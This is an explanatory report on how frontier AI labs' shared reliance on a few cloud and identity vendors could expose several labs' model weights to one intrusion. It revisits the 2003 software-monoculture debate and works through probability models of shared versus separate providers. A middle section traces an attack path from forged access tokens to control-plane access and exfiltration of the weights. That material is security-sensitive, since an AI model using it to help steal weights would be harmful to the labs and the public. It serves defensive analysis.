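# Frontier AI labs' shared dependence on a few cloud and identity vendors

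## What the labs rent and how one intrusion could reach several of them

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Training and running these models takes very large numbers of specialised chips. Several labs rent much of that hardware, along with the software that controls who can log in, from a small group of vendors. The biggest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers, and more than one lab rents from each. An intruder who broke into one vendor might therefore be able to steal the most valuable property of several labs at once. Security specialists raised a similar concern in 2003 about the world's reliance on Microsoft's software. They called it a monoculture, meaning that so many people rely on one product or vendor that a single flaw affects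 them all.

### Model weights

The property in question is a model's weights, the very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who has a copy and enough chips can run the model without its developer.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how labs could keep model weights from being copied. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief with the weights would avoid the training cost and need only computing power and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights,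 and thought an attacker might work it out from them.

A company can cancel a stolen password within minutes and, with more trouble, replace a stolen encryption key, but it can do nothing comparable about copied weights. On its own service a lab can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it loses all of these controls when someone else runs a stolen copy of the model. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. A stolen model loses value as better ones appear, but the developer has no way to speed this up.

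Weights are in one respect easier to guard than a lab's other secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a lab can keep weights on a few secured servers, whereas research know-how spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Access to the weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them. Because weights are compact, however, an intruder also has a definite thing to look for.

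### What the labs buy

Computing power for training is the most visible thing the labs rent. A cloud provider divides its machines among customers, and each customer's separate share is called a tenant. Software called the control plane creates and configures every tenant's machines and storage and grants access to them. Customers send it instructions, but the provider runs it. According to the Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, the services that AI work uses include scheduling software for training jobs, storage for datasets and weights, logging that investigators need after a break-in, and systems that control who can access what.

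Labs also rent the infrastructure they use to serve models to customers. Serving requires copies of the weights on many machines that stay connected to the internet all day, because customers expect an answer within seconds. Labs therefore cannot keep a commercial model in a closed research environment, as they can a training run, and each additional copy needs the same protection as the original. RAND treats neglected copies, such as backups and leftover training files, as a separate route to theft.

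Labs also depend on identity providers, services that check who a user or program is and tell other systems to let them in. Labs need this for their employees, their customers and their own software. A break-in to the customer login exposes accounts and perhaps conversations. Employee logins can lead to source code and model weights. So can machine credentials, the secrets one program uses to prove its identity to another, and no person is involved who might notice something odd. The same supplier may serve more than one of these groups at a lab. SecurityBrief Asia, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that OpenAI already protected its staff and infrastructure with hardware security keys made by Yubico and was extending them to outside users of its cybersecurity programme.

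Labs have a security reason to rent these services. RAND advised organisations with modest security budgets to use established cloud and identity products unmodified, because home-made ones are more likely to introduce vulnerabilities than to fix them. It considered proprietary work worthwhile only for organisations aiming to withstand organised criminals or more capable attackers.

### From a login to the weights

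OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) gives a fairly detailed account of how the lab's staff get to its model weights. It covers research supercomputers built on Microsoft's Azure. The arrangement has probably changed since, but it shows the kind of path an intruder would have to follow. Suppose an engineer there wants to load a stored model onto a cluster of chips.

The engineer first logs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, which checks the credentials and looks for signs that the login is unusual. An attacker who tricks this engineer has attacked one lab, but an intruder inside the identity provider might add or reset credentials for accounts at any tenant within reach. Security people call an intrusion into the vendor itself, rather than into one customer's account, a provider-level compromise.

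After the login, Entra ID issues an access token, a digital pass that other systems accept as proof of identity. A token typically records who the holder is, which service it is for and when it expires. The identity provider signs it with a signing key, a secret number that only the provider should have. Other services verify the signature with a matching public number and normally do not check with the provider that a login took place. Anyone who steals the signing key can therefore create tokens for people who never logged in. Hardware security keys do not prevent this, because the forger skips the login.

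An intrusion at one cloud vendor has already reached several of its customers. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) traced the theft of US officials' email to tokens forged with a Microsoft signing key from 2016. The board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents, called such keys the crown jewels of a cloud provider. The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's authentication system let it open business and government mailboxes too. How far a stolen key reaches depends on what each receiving service checks, and customers can rarely inspect those checks.

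A valid token proves only an engineer's identity, and the engineer still needs permission. OpenAI built its own service, AccessManager, to manage permissions. Access to storage that holds weights requires approval from several people and expires after a set time. These rules protect well against a rogue employee or a hijacked account. But Azure authenticates and authorises each request to the storage, so an intruder who controlled the relevant part of Azure's control plane might be able to add the permission without approval. OpenAI also connects the storage to its research environment by private network links, so a forged token presented from the open internet might not give access. These links are also a cloud feature, so they protect better against a stolen key than against an intruder in the control plane.

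The intruder next has to make the stored weights readable. In its benchmark for resisting professional but opportunistic hackers, RAND recommends strongly encrypting weights and keeping the decryption keys in a key management system, which releases or uses them only for authorised callers. In its account, OpenAI mentions key management services for credentials and other secrets but does not specify how it encrypts its weights. This kind of encryption protects the weights if someone steals a disk. It does much less against a forged token if the key service accepts the same tokens as the storage, because one forged token then gives access to both.

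RAND's higher benchmarks require two independent layers of security against criminal syndicates and insiders, four against most state operations and eight against the most determined ones. Layers that all rely on the same identity provider seem unlikely to count as independent.

Finally, the decrypted weights go into the memory of the chips that run the model. The danger there comes from whoever controls the machine, which in a rented data centre includes the provider's administrators and anyone who has taken over their tools. Other software on the same machine can also be a risk. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let a malicious program read data left in a graphics chip's memory. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* lists better protection inside AI chips among the areas that still need research and investment.

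The thief must then get the file out. OpenAI's research environment blocks outgoing traffic except to a short list of approved destinations, and RAND considered the size of frontier models an advantage for defenders, because terabytes are hard to move unnoticed. Both safeguards depend on the copy leaving through the lab's network. An intruder inside the provider's storage system might copy the data to another tenant without crossing that network. Whether the lab would notice depends on its own monitoring and the provider's logs. OpenAI says it deliberately withholds the details of its detection systems.

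### Outages and intrusions

A vendor can fail its customers through an outage, in which nobody can use the service, or an intrusion, in which an outsider gains access to it. Evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. Both can be common-mode failures, in which several systems fail together because they share a part.

An intrusion is harder to notice than an outage because the service keeps working, and unlike an outage it can expose customers' secrets. The 2023 attackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and the State Department, a customer, spotted them and told Microsoft. When the Cyber Safety Review Board reported in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the attackers had obtained the key.

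Outages and theft also call for different remedies. A lab that runs the same work on two or more cloud providers (multi-cloud) can keep serving customers when one of them goes down. But if it stores its model weights with each provider, a thief has more places to steal them from. An outage that stops several labs on the same morning is good evidence that they share a vendor, but it does little to show that an intruder at the vendor could steal their models.

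### The four premises

The claim that shared vendors put the weights of several labs at joint risk needs all four of the following to be true.

1. Several labs share vendors, and share them somewhere on the path to the weights. A common payroll company would not matter much. Some sharing hides below the vendor's name: the Atlantic Council notes that cloud services built independently can contain similar flaws because they use the same open-source components, so labs on rival clouds may have more in common than their contracts suggest.

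2. A compromise of a vendor reaches many tenants. The key stolen in 2023 could, together with the other flaw, open essentially any account on Microsoft's hosted email service, and the attackers used it against 22 organisations. Other break-ins might yield one region, one support tool or one customer. What matters is how the vendor has divided its own systems, which outsiders mostly learn after something has gone wrong.

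3. The compromise reaches weights, and not only email or code. In 2023 the attackers took email, about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. A forged token was enough for that. Weights guarded in the way OpenAI described would also require the intruder to get past the permissions and the private network, deal with any encryption and move a very large file. An intruder deep enough in the control plane might manage all of it, but evidence that vendors lose email does not establish that.

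4. Joint exposure is worse than the same number of separate thefts. If each lab's own chance of losing its weights stays the same, sharing a vendor does not change the average number of thefts. It bunches them together, so that there are more years with none and a few with several. Bunching could well be worse, because after a separate theft the remaining labs have a warning and some time to act on it, and after a joint one there may be no remaining labs. On the other side, rival labs' models often have similar abilities, and a thief who already has one of them may gain little from the next.

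## The 2003 argument against software monoculture and its critics

The fear that one flaw could expose many organisations at once predates the cloud. It drew wide attention on 24 September 2003, when seven security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report on Microsoft Windows, which by one estimate they cited had more than 97 percent of its market. *CyberInsecurity* compared software to crops. One blight can destroy a farmer's whole crop if it is all one variety, but only part of it if the farmer plants several. Likewise, computers that run the same operating system share its flaws, so a program that can break into one can break into the rest.

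Geer and colleagues were mainly concerned with worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer over a network. The Nimda and Slammer worms had attacked millions of Windows machines, and they spread quickly because each new target was largely predictable. Geer and colleagues called this cascade failure and distinguished it from an attack on a single indispensable computer, such as one that handles emergency calls or flight control. They thought advanced societies had mostly assigned their best people to protect such computers, which would be impossible for every home and office PC.

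A company with two identical servers can survive a disk failure in one of them, but a worm will infect both. Only a different kind of machine limits the damage, so *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* argued that governments should treat the variety of operating systems as a security matter.

*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* also criticized the complexity of Microsoft's software and the number of patches it needed. The paper estimated that Microsoft's operating systems had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as their competitors. It based this on estimates that they had four to six times as much code, and on a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. The figure is therefore an inference from code size, not a count of flaws. The evidence about patches is firmer. By mid-September 2003, Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches (fixes to released software)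 that year, about one every six days, and few users could keep up. Slammer struck six months after Microsoft had released the patch that would have stopped it.

The other complaint in "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" was lock-in. Microsoft had tied Office and its browser so closely to Windows, through undocumented connections, that customers could not replace one part, and people who exchanged documents with Office users needed Office too. The paper called for Microsoft to publish the specifications of those connections, help others build alternative components, and settle future designs with the rest of the industry. It also proposed requiring Microsoft to offer Office on rival systems and barring any operating system from having more than half of the installed machines in a critical industry or in government. It argued that splitting the company in two would do little good because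 that would leave two monopolies.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members included Microsoft's direct competitors Sun and Oracle, published the report and wrote an introduction to it. Accounts differ on who paid for the work. Bridis (2003), in the Associated Press story *Technology Firm With Ties to Microsoft Fires Executive Over Criticism*, reported that the association funded it. Geer had said that it was a personal initiative of the seven authors and that nobody, including the association, paid for it, according to Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* (2003). The lock-in chapter is close to the arguments of the association's long antitrust campaign, but the cascade argument does not depend on that chapter and would hold for a dominant system that customers had chosen freely.

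Daniel Geer, the lead author, was chief technology officer of @stake, a security firm that did business with Microsoft. @stake dismissed him the day after publication. Microsoft denied any part in the decision. An @stake official told Computerworld that the issue was respect for clients rather than the report's content. The firm's research director accepted the report's basic premise about diversity but called it one-sided.

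### Geer's arithmetic

In December 2005 Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, put rough numbers on the danger to a single company. Suppose the company has *y* computers, and each has a probability *x* of catching an infection from outside over some period. One computer escapes with probability 1 − *x*. If infections strike independently, all of them escape with probability (1 − *x*)^*y*. Geer assumed that any infection that gets in will spread to every machine, so the chance of losing the whole company is

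1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*.

This probability equals one half when *x* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*y*). For 5,000 computers, *x* is about 0.00014, or one in 7,200, and for 100,000 computers it is one in 144,000. Geer then assumed there were 25 million websites. If each employee of the smaller company visited one at random, about 3,400 infected sites would be enough to give the company an even chance of losing everything. For the larger company, the figure was about 175.

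Much of the effect comes from size alone, since a company with 5,000 computers has 5,000 possible entry points, whatever software they run. Monoculture matters because of the assumption that one infected computer will infect the rest. Geer did not calculate the risk for a company with mixed systems, but his formula covers it. If half of the 5,000 computers ran a second operating system that the same worm could not infect, and the risk per machine stayed at one in 7,200, each half would have a 29 percent chance of being infected, and the chance of losing both would be about 9 percent. The chance of losing at least one half would still be 50 percent, so diversity in this example does not prevent a break-in but makes total loss much less likely.

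Geer estimated in the essay that attackers controlled perhaps 15 percent of all PCs, but his figures of 30,000 new captures a day, 100 days before repair and 200 million machines give 1.5 percent. The formula for the company does not depend on this estimate. Geer also cited work by Sean Gorman at George Mason University, which found that conditions worsened sharply once a single platform reached 43 percent of communicating machines. That would make the 2003 limit of 50 percent slightly too high.

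### Popularity, cost and the trouble with two

Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, thought the report had blamed the wrong thing. He argued in a research note that attackers target the systems with the most users, according to *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* (Olavsrud, 2003). Macintosh users had regularly suffered from viruses when Apple had a double-digit market share, and 16 of the 29 security advisories the Computer Emergency Response Team had issued in the last year concerned Linux or other open-source products. He concluded that a company that added a second system would have to deal with the security problems of both.

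Geer partly agreed: "If the monoculture was all Linux, it would be just as bad." His argument was about market share and would apply to any vendor. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, gave two separate reasons why common products suffer more: they attract more attackers, and an infection spreads faster because its next target is likely to be running the same product. Gartenberg's objection deals with the first. If four systems each had a quarter of the market, attackers might well write worms for all four, but each worm would fail on three out of every four machines it tried.

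The objection that diversity costs more is harder to answer. *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) presents the debate in two short essays. Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their aircraft to save on purchasing and maintenance, rather than buying many types in case one has a design defect. Geer argued that monocultures also have running costs, just as single-crop farms need ever more fertiliser and pesticide, and that in computing these costs are hidden in the labour of system administrators.

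Bruce Schneier, another of the seven authors, later moved some way towards the critics. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) still held that monoculture is dangerous but found three flaws in the analysis. First, computers that share an operating system differ in their firewalls, settings and patches, and he estimated that the Storm worm had reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity takes expertise, and he argued that one system locked down by experts is far safer than two maintained by less expert staff. Third, he argued that two systems are hardly better than one, whereas South American potato farmers, the usual example of safe variety, grow hundreds of kinds.

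Microsoft's Scott Charney had made the last point earlier. He said in CRN's *Security Guru* that more use of Linux would produce only a "duoculture", and that real diversity would take thousands of operating systems, which could hardly work together. Cowan (2003) estimated in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, a message to a security mailing list, that two different systems take an attacker about twice the effort of one and cost the defender about twice as much. That may be worthwhile against an amateur, but an intelligence service can probably double its effort easily. In a 2004 debate that eWeek covered, Geer argued for only a handful of operating systems, each with a sizeable share.

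The software market had diversified little by June 2013, a decade after the 2003 argument. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018) shows this with a measure from ecology, the effective number of species. If the systems in a market have shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the measure is exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), so four systems with equal shares score 4. Desktop computers, with Windows at 91.5 percent, Mac at 7.2 and Linux at 1.3, scored 1.39. The world's 500 fastest supercomputers were even less diverse, at 1.27. Their dominant system was free and open-source, so lock-in by a monopolist cannot be the general explanation.

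*Risks of Monoculture*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, gives a plausible explanation of why software monocultures form. Each buyer gains from choosing the popular product because support is easy to find, while the extra risk falls on everyone. A frontier lab choosing a cloud provider is in much the same position.

### When uniform machines are safer

The question came up again in October 2007, when the US Air Force had a group of experts discuss the dangers of its decision to run virtually identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University wrote up the results in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008). They found that the danger depends on how the attacker gets in.

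Many attackers exploit bad settings, or software that a user or administrator should not have installed. Uniformity helps prevent these attacks because a few experts can design one careful configuration for everybody, whereas someone in a mixed organisation will almost certainly misconfigure a machine. Other attackers exploit programming errors, and uniformity makes these attacks worse because every machine contains the same error. A third group exploits the fact that computers in one office network usually trust each other more than they trust outsiders, so an attacker who controls any of them can use it to reach the others. Variety makes this easier because the attacker can pick whichever machine has a flaw they can use.

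Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with uniform desktops while adding other defences. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) reached the same conclusion for a wider audience. Their evidence is weak on how common each kind of attack was. The participants believed that bad settings were the main source of break-ins, but they had no figures and thought the National Security Agency might have some. They also expected attackers to change method once the easy openings were closed, so even good figures on current attacks would have been a poor guide to later ones.

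The underlying question is how many machines an attacker needs. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman cite a study of 2,270 flaws found over 18 years in 11 operating systems, which reported large potential gains from mixing them. But that study concerned systems in which several copies do the same work and the whole keeps functioning when an attacker controls a minority of them, so the attacker must break into several copies that run different operating systems. In the Air Force's networks, breaking into one machine was enough, as it is for stealing a file that its owner stores in several places.

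### Artificial diversity

A proposal that predates the 2003 report promised both cheap, uniform administration and varied targets for attackers. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) observed that computers were more alike than they needed to be. A programming language leaves many details open, such as where in memory a program puts its data. Manufacturers settle these details the same way in every copy of a program, although legitimate programs work with any of the choices. Forrest and colleagues suggested choosing them at random, so that each copy would behave the same for its user but differently for an intruder. Geer thought Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" in this context.

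Forrest and colleagues tested the idea on a buffer overflow, a common attack in which an intruder sends a program more data than it has reserved space for. The surplus overwrites a nearby address that tells the program where to continue, so the program runs the intruder's instructions instead. This works only if the intruder knows exactly how far away that address lies. They therefore altered a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, to add a random amount of padding, from 8 to 64 bytes, to every reserved space larger than 16 bytes. A known attack on the Linux printing program then failed, and the two programs they timed ran at practically the same speed as before. There were only eight possible amounts of padding, so a persistent attacker could have guessed the right one, and the test did little more than establish the principle.

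Microsoft adopted the approach on a large scale. When it announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble the layout of its code in memory, Geer spoke of "total vindication", as Naraine (2006) reported in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*. An attack prepared for one layout will usually crash a program that has a different layout instead of taking it over. Schneider's report explains why this is only a partial defence. The protection is probabilistic, and it turns theft or tampering into an outage, which doesn't help an organisation that can't tolerate outages. It also depends on keeping the random layout secret, and the record a program leaves when it crashes can reveal that layout. Researchers had already defeated several such schemes. A patient attacker could also steal the particular version that the target runs and study it, as *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*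 (2019) mentions.

Two later proposals try to avoid the need for a secret or for variety. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues ran several versions of a program side by side on the same input and watched for differences in behaviour, so that an attacker would have to break all of them with a single input. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis used uniformity as an advantage by having many identical copies of a program monitor for attacks, with the first to detect one warning the others.

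None of these methods helps when the flaw is in a program's specified behaviour, as Forrest and colleagues acknowledged. Nor do they help when the weakness is in a shared protocol, the common rules by which machines communicate.

### From copied programs to a running service

In 2003 each Windows customer had its own copy and could decide when to install a patch, put a firewall in front of the machine, or unplug it. A lab that uses a hosted identity provider has no copy, because the vendor runs the service on its own machines for all its customers.

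When engineers at a cloud vendor repair a flaw in the service itself, they repair it for every customer, including those who never heard of it. This removes one of the main worries of 2003, when the Slammer worm succeeded because so many owners had left a patch uninstalled for six months. Attackers also cannot copy the service and practise on it unobserved, though this makes it harder for honest researchers to inspect it too.

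Customers give up control in return. A lab that learns of a flaw in its identity provider cannot patch it, and may have no defence except to stop using the service, which would lock out its own staff. It also cannot hold back an update it distrusts. In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, a faulty update to a security product crashed Windows machines around the world. That product was a hybrid that ran on customers' computers but took its updates from the vendor.

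A worm has to spread from site to site, and the local differences that Schneier described stop it at many of them. An intruder inside the vendor does not have to spread this way, because the vendor's systems already connect to every tenant. A customer's firewall and careful patching offer little protection against an instruction that arrives through the cloud's own control plane. Birman and Schneider noticed an early form of this problem in 2008, when they warned the Air Force about software that divides one physical machine among several servers. An attacker who breaks that software gains control of all the servers on the machine.

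The comparison with Windows fits worst for secrets such as signing keys. Artificial diversity defeats attacks that depend on accidental details of a program, but an attack using a stolen signing key, as in the 2023 thefts from Microsoft's customers, does not depend on such details. The closest equivalent to crop variety would be a different key for each group of customers, which only the vendor can arrange.

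A large identity provider therefore looks more like the indispensable single computer of the 2003 report than like one of its millions of identical desktops. For such targets, Geer's essay in *Monoculture* relied little on variety and said that operators must spend enough on layers of defence, and on duplicates, to make an attack not worth its cost. Protection against theft would depend mostly on the layers. Geer's examples of such targets were an airport's radar, the Federal Reserve's payment network and the GPS satellites, which are run by public bodies that would have to answer for their failure. A cloud company sets its own security budget, and if an intruder took a customer's model weights, the customer would probably bear most of the loss.

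## When a shared vendor raises the risk and when it lowers it

Four labs that share one cloud provider all depend on that company's defences, but using four different providers would give intruders four companies to attack. In a small probability model, the safer arrangement depends on which outcome one most wants to avoid.

Let *p* be the chance that, in a given year, someone breaks into a provider deeply enough to copy the model weights it holds. This one number covers several steps, because the intruder has to get into the provider, reach the labs' tenants and defeat whatever else protects the weights. A lab that stores complete copies with *n* providers keeps its weights secret only if all *n* hold out. If the providers fail independently of one another, the chance that the lab loses its weights is

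1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

This is Geer's formula for an office network, with cloud providers in place of PCs.

The examples here assume a 2 percent yearly chance of a successful attack on each provider, a figure chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Nobody knows the real figure. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, points out that estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs vary by a factor of a million. Estimates of how often one succeeds against a cloud provider are unlikely to be much more reliable.

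*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini 2004) argues that probability applies even to deliberate attacks. Some security specialists object that an intruder knows what he is doing, but the system's owner still doesn't know when the next successful attack will come, and a probability expresses the strength of the owner's belief about that time. Littlewood and Strigini thought such models were mainly useful for comparing designs, not for making accurate forecasts, because one design can be better than another over a wide range of values for the unknown numbers.

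### Three arrangements for four labs

| Arrangement | At least one lab loses its weights | All four lose them in the same year | Expected number of labs hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each lab has its own provider | 7.76% | 0.000016% | 0.08 |
| All four use one provider | 2% | 2% | 0.08 |
| All four keep copies with the same three providers | 5.88% | 5.88% | 0.235 |

If four labs each face a 2 percent chance of theft per year and use separate providers with independent risks, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.76 percent. The chance that all four are robbed in the same year is 0.02⁴, or about once in six million years. With one shared provider, either all four labs are robbed or none is, so the chance of at least one theft and the chance of four are both 2 percent.

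The expected number of labs hit is 0.08 a year whether the four labs share a provider or use separate ones, and sharing only changes whether they are hit together. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is 55 percent with separate providers and 18 percent with a shared one, but every theft from the shared provider takes all four models. With separate providers, the chance that all four labs lose their weights within the decade is only about 0.1 percent, and the thefts would probably come years apart.

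An individual lab therefore has little reason to avoid the provider its rivals use, because its own risk is 2 percent either way and any extra harm from a joint theft falls mostly on other people. Real labs are between these arrangements, since they share some vendors and not others.

### Copies on several clouds

Storing weights with three providers instead of one nearly triples each lab's risk of theft, from 2 to 5.88 percent, because a thief needs only one of the copies. Each provider would have to cut its own risk to about 0.67 percent to bring the lab's risk back to 2 percent.

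The same copies protect very well against outages. If each provider is down 0.1 percent of the time, a lab with one provider is offline for nearly nine hours a year. If outages are independent, all three providers are down together for about a thirtieth of a second a year. Real outages are not independent, but the gain is still likely to be large.

Researchers who design fault-tolerant systems have long known about this conflict. Schneider (2007), writing about techniques that keep a service correct even when some of its copies misbehave, called replication "antithetical to confidentiality".

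Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, examined an electric motor that sends encrypted sensor readings to its controller over three separate wires. The controller takes a vote among the readings, so an attacker must break the encryption on two wires to feed it false data but on only one to read the data. More wires make accidents less likely and usually make spying easier. Giving each wire its own key made forgery harder without making spying easier, whereas using a different encryption product on each wire involved a trade-off between preventing forgery and preventing spying. A lab that adds another cloud is in much the same position as a designer who adds another encryption product, because a hidden flaw in any one cloud or product can reveal the secret.

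Secret sharing, which Littlewood and Strigini mention, offers a partial solution for stored weights. It splits a secret into pieces so that a thief needs several of them. Suppose a lab encrypts its backups, keeps a copy with each of three providers, and splits the decryption key among them so that any two of the three pieces recover it. An intruder then has to break into two providers in the same year, which has a chance of about 0.12 percent, and the lab can still restore its backup if one provider disappears. This doesn't help with the copies that serve customers, because the chips that run a model need the whole model in readable form.

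### How harm grows with the number of labs

Whether rare joint thefts are worse than frequent single ones depends on how the harm grows as more labs lose their weights. If one stolen frontier model already lets a thief do most of the damage, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one theft, and sharing a provider cuts it from 7.76 to 2 percent. Sharing may also limit how many groups end up with a model, since four separate intrusions would probably involve different groups.

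The comparison reverses if each further theft does more harm than the one before, as two made-up scales show. On one scale, the first theft in a year does one unit of harm and each further theft does half a unit. The expected harm is then 0.079 units a year with separate providers and 0.05 with a shared one. On the other scale, harm grows with the square of the number of labs hit, so thefts from four labs do sixteen times as much harm as a theft from one. The expected harm is then 0.085 units a year with separate providers and 0.32 with a shared one, almost four times as much.

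Roughly, sharing a vendor is worse if losing four models at once is more than four times as bad as losing one. For the labs' investors, the losses may add up, in which case sharing makes no difference on average. For a public worried about misuse, the answer depends on how much more a thief could do with four models than with three, and there is no record of such thefts.

The closest available data are on ordinary breaches. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) cites figures from the security firms RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute that put the median cost of a breach at $77,200 when it affects one organisation and $999,500 when it affects several. The second figure is about 13 times the first, but without knowing how many organisations each breach affected, we can't tell whether costs grow faster than the number of victims. Big organisations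 may also be more likely to have breaches that spread.

### How much safer a shared provider has to be

A shared provider need not have the same risk as the separate ones. Call its yearly risk *q*, and keep the four separate providers at 2 percent. The shared provider is better at preventing any theft at all as long as

*q* < 1 − (1 − 0.02)⁴ = 7.76 percent.

Suppose four labs can either use separate vendors, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being breached in a given year, or share one vendor whose chance is *q*. Assume a breach hits every lab that uses the vendor. The shared vendor lowers the chance that at least one lab is hit if *q* is below about 7.8 percent, almost four times the risk at each separate vendor. It lowers the expected number of labs hit only if *q* is below 2 percent. To lower the chance of losing all four labs in one year, *q* would have to be below 0.000016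 percent, which no company could credibly promise.

A simple model of banks by Asensio and colleagues (2022), cited in Lopez and Nkameni's July 2026 study of cloud insurance, gives a similar result. Moving the banks' computing to the cloud makes the system as a whole more resilient only if the cloud provider is significantly more resilient than the individual banks were.

### Attackers and budgets

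So far *p* has been a fixed number, like the chance of a flood. But intruders choose their targets, and a provider that holds four labs' weights is a more attractive target than one that holds a single lab's.

Geer and two co-authors calculated how a provider's chance of stopping every attack falls as the number of attacks grows. A provider that stops 99.9 percent of attacks has a 63 percent chance of stopping all of 459, but less than a 1 percent chance of stopping all of 4,608. They compared this provider with a small firm that stops 75 percent of attacks. If the small firm expects one attack in the period, it gains by handing its security to the provider only if the provider faces 287 attacks or fewer. If it expects two, the limit is about 575. If it expects none, it is always better off handling its own security.

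Suppose the four labs use separate providers, each of which faces 20 serious attacks a year and has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one. Each provider then has about a 2 percent risk of a breach per year. If the labs move to one provider with equally good defenses, and all the attackers follow them, that provider faces 80 attacks and its risk is about 7.7 percent. This is almost exactly the chance that at least one of the separate providers would have been breached, so sharing no longer has its only advantage, a lower chance of any breach. The expected number of labs hit per year also rises from 0.08 to 0.31. To bring its risk back to 2 percent, the shared provider would need a 99.975 percent chance of stopping each attack.

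Banks and governments also use the hyperscalers, so foreign intelligence services have reason to attack these companies whether or not a lab rents from them. Storing a lab's weights there might not increase the number of attacks very much, but it exposes the lab to attacks aimed at other customers.

Large companies should be able to afford better defences. Geer and colleagues give the example of antivirus software, where a vendor with more users sees new malware sooner. But they also cite data on 300 companies. Those with more than 5,000 employees took a median of 157 days longer than small ones to fix three quarters of the known flaws that attackers were not yet using. The sample covers enterprises in general, and a hyperscaler may well be faster than the typical large company.

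Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020), in *Efficient Cyber Risk*, a working paper about financial markets, let attackers and defenders both choose how much to spend. An attacker who spends *a* against a platform with defences *d* succeeds with probability 1 − exp(−*a*/*d*). More spending always helps the attacker, but each extra dollar adds less. If the prize is worth *V* to the attacker, the best amount to spend makes the chance of success

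1 − *d*/*V*,

and an attacker facing defences greater than *V* does not bother. To keep the risk constant, the platform's defences have to grow in proportion to the prize.

In this model a 2 percent risk means that *d* is 98 percent of *V*, so the attack is barely worth attempting. If storing four labs' weights quadruples *V* and the provider spends nothing more on defence, the risk jumps to 75.5 percent. The real increase would be much smaller, because *V* already includes the data of every other customer, and because a thief who has one model may not value the next as highly. Still, a risk estimate made when a provider held little of value may be far too low once it holds several labs' models.

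Brolley and his co-authors also found that in a large market, a single platform spends more on security than competing platforms do, and attacks on it succeed less often. They still concluded that clients would be worse off with it, partly because it charges more. They suggested that governments keep the competing platforms and set a minimum level of security spending. They warned that sharing a security system across several platforms has the same effect as a merger, since one successful attack on the system exposes everything it protects.

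Clients who divide their money between two platforms lose only part of it if a thief robs one, but labs can't protect a model's weights this way. A lab that stores the weights with two providers has a full copy at each, so a thief needs to breach only one to steal the whole model. A lab with several models could place each one with a different provider, but it could not then use the other providers to keep a model running during an outage.

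The platforms in the model also bear little of the loss when an intruder robs them, since they lose only their fee. A cloud provider would risk its reputation as well.

### Components that separate providers share

The 0.000016 percent figure for four simultaneous thefts assumes that the providers fail independently, which Littlewood and Strigini would not have accepted without evidence. In experiments where separate teams wrote their own versions of the same software, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Using several versions still helped, but less than people had hoped.

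They express the problem with a formula that applies to two providers, A and B. The chance that both fall in the same year is

*Q*ₐ*Q*ᵦ + cov(*θ*ₐ, *θ*ᵦ).

*Q*ₐ and *Q*ᵦ are the providers' average risks, and *θ*ₐ and *θ*ᵦ are their risks under particular conditions, such as a particular kind of attack. The covariance measures how far the two risks rise and fall together. It is zero if the providers' weaknesses are unrelated, and it can be negative if each is strong where the other is weak.

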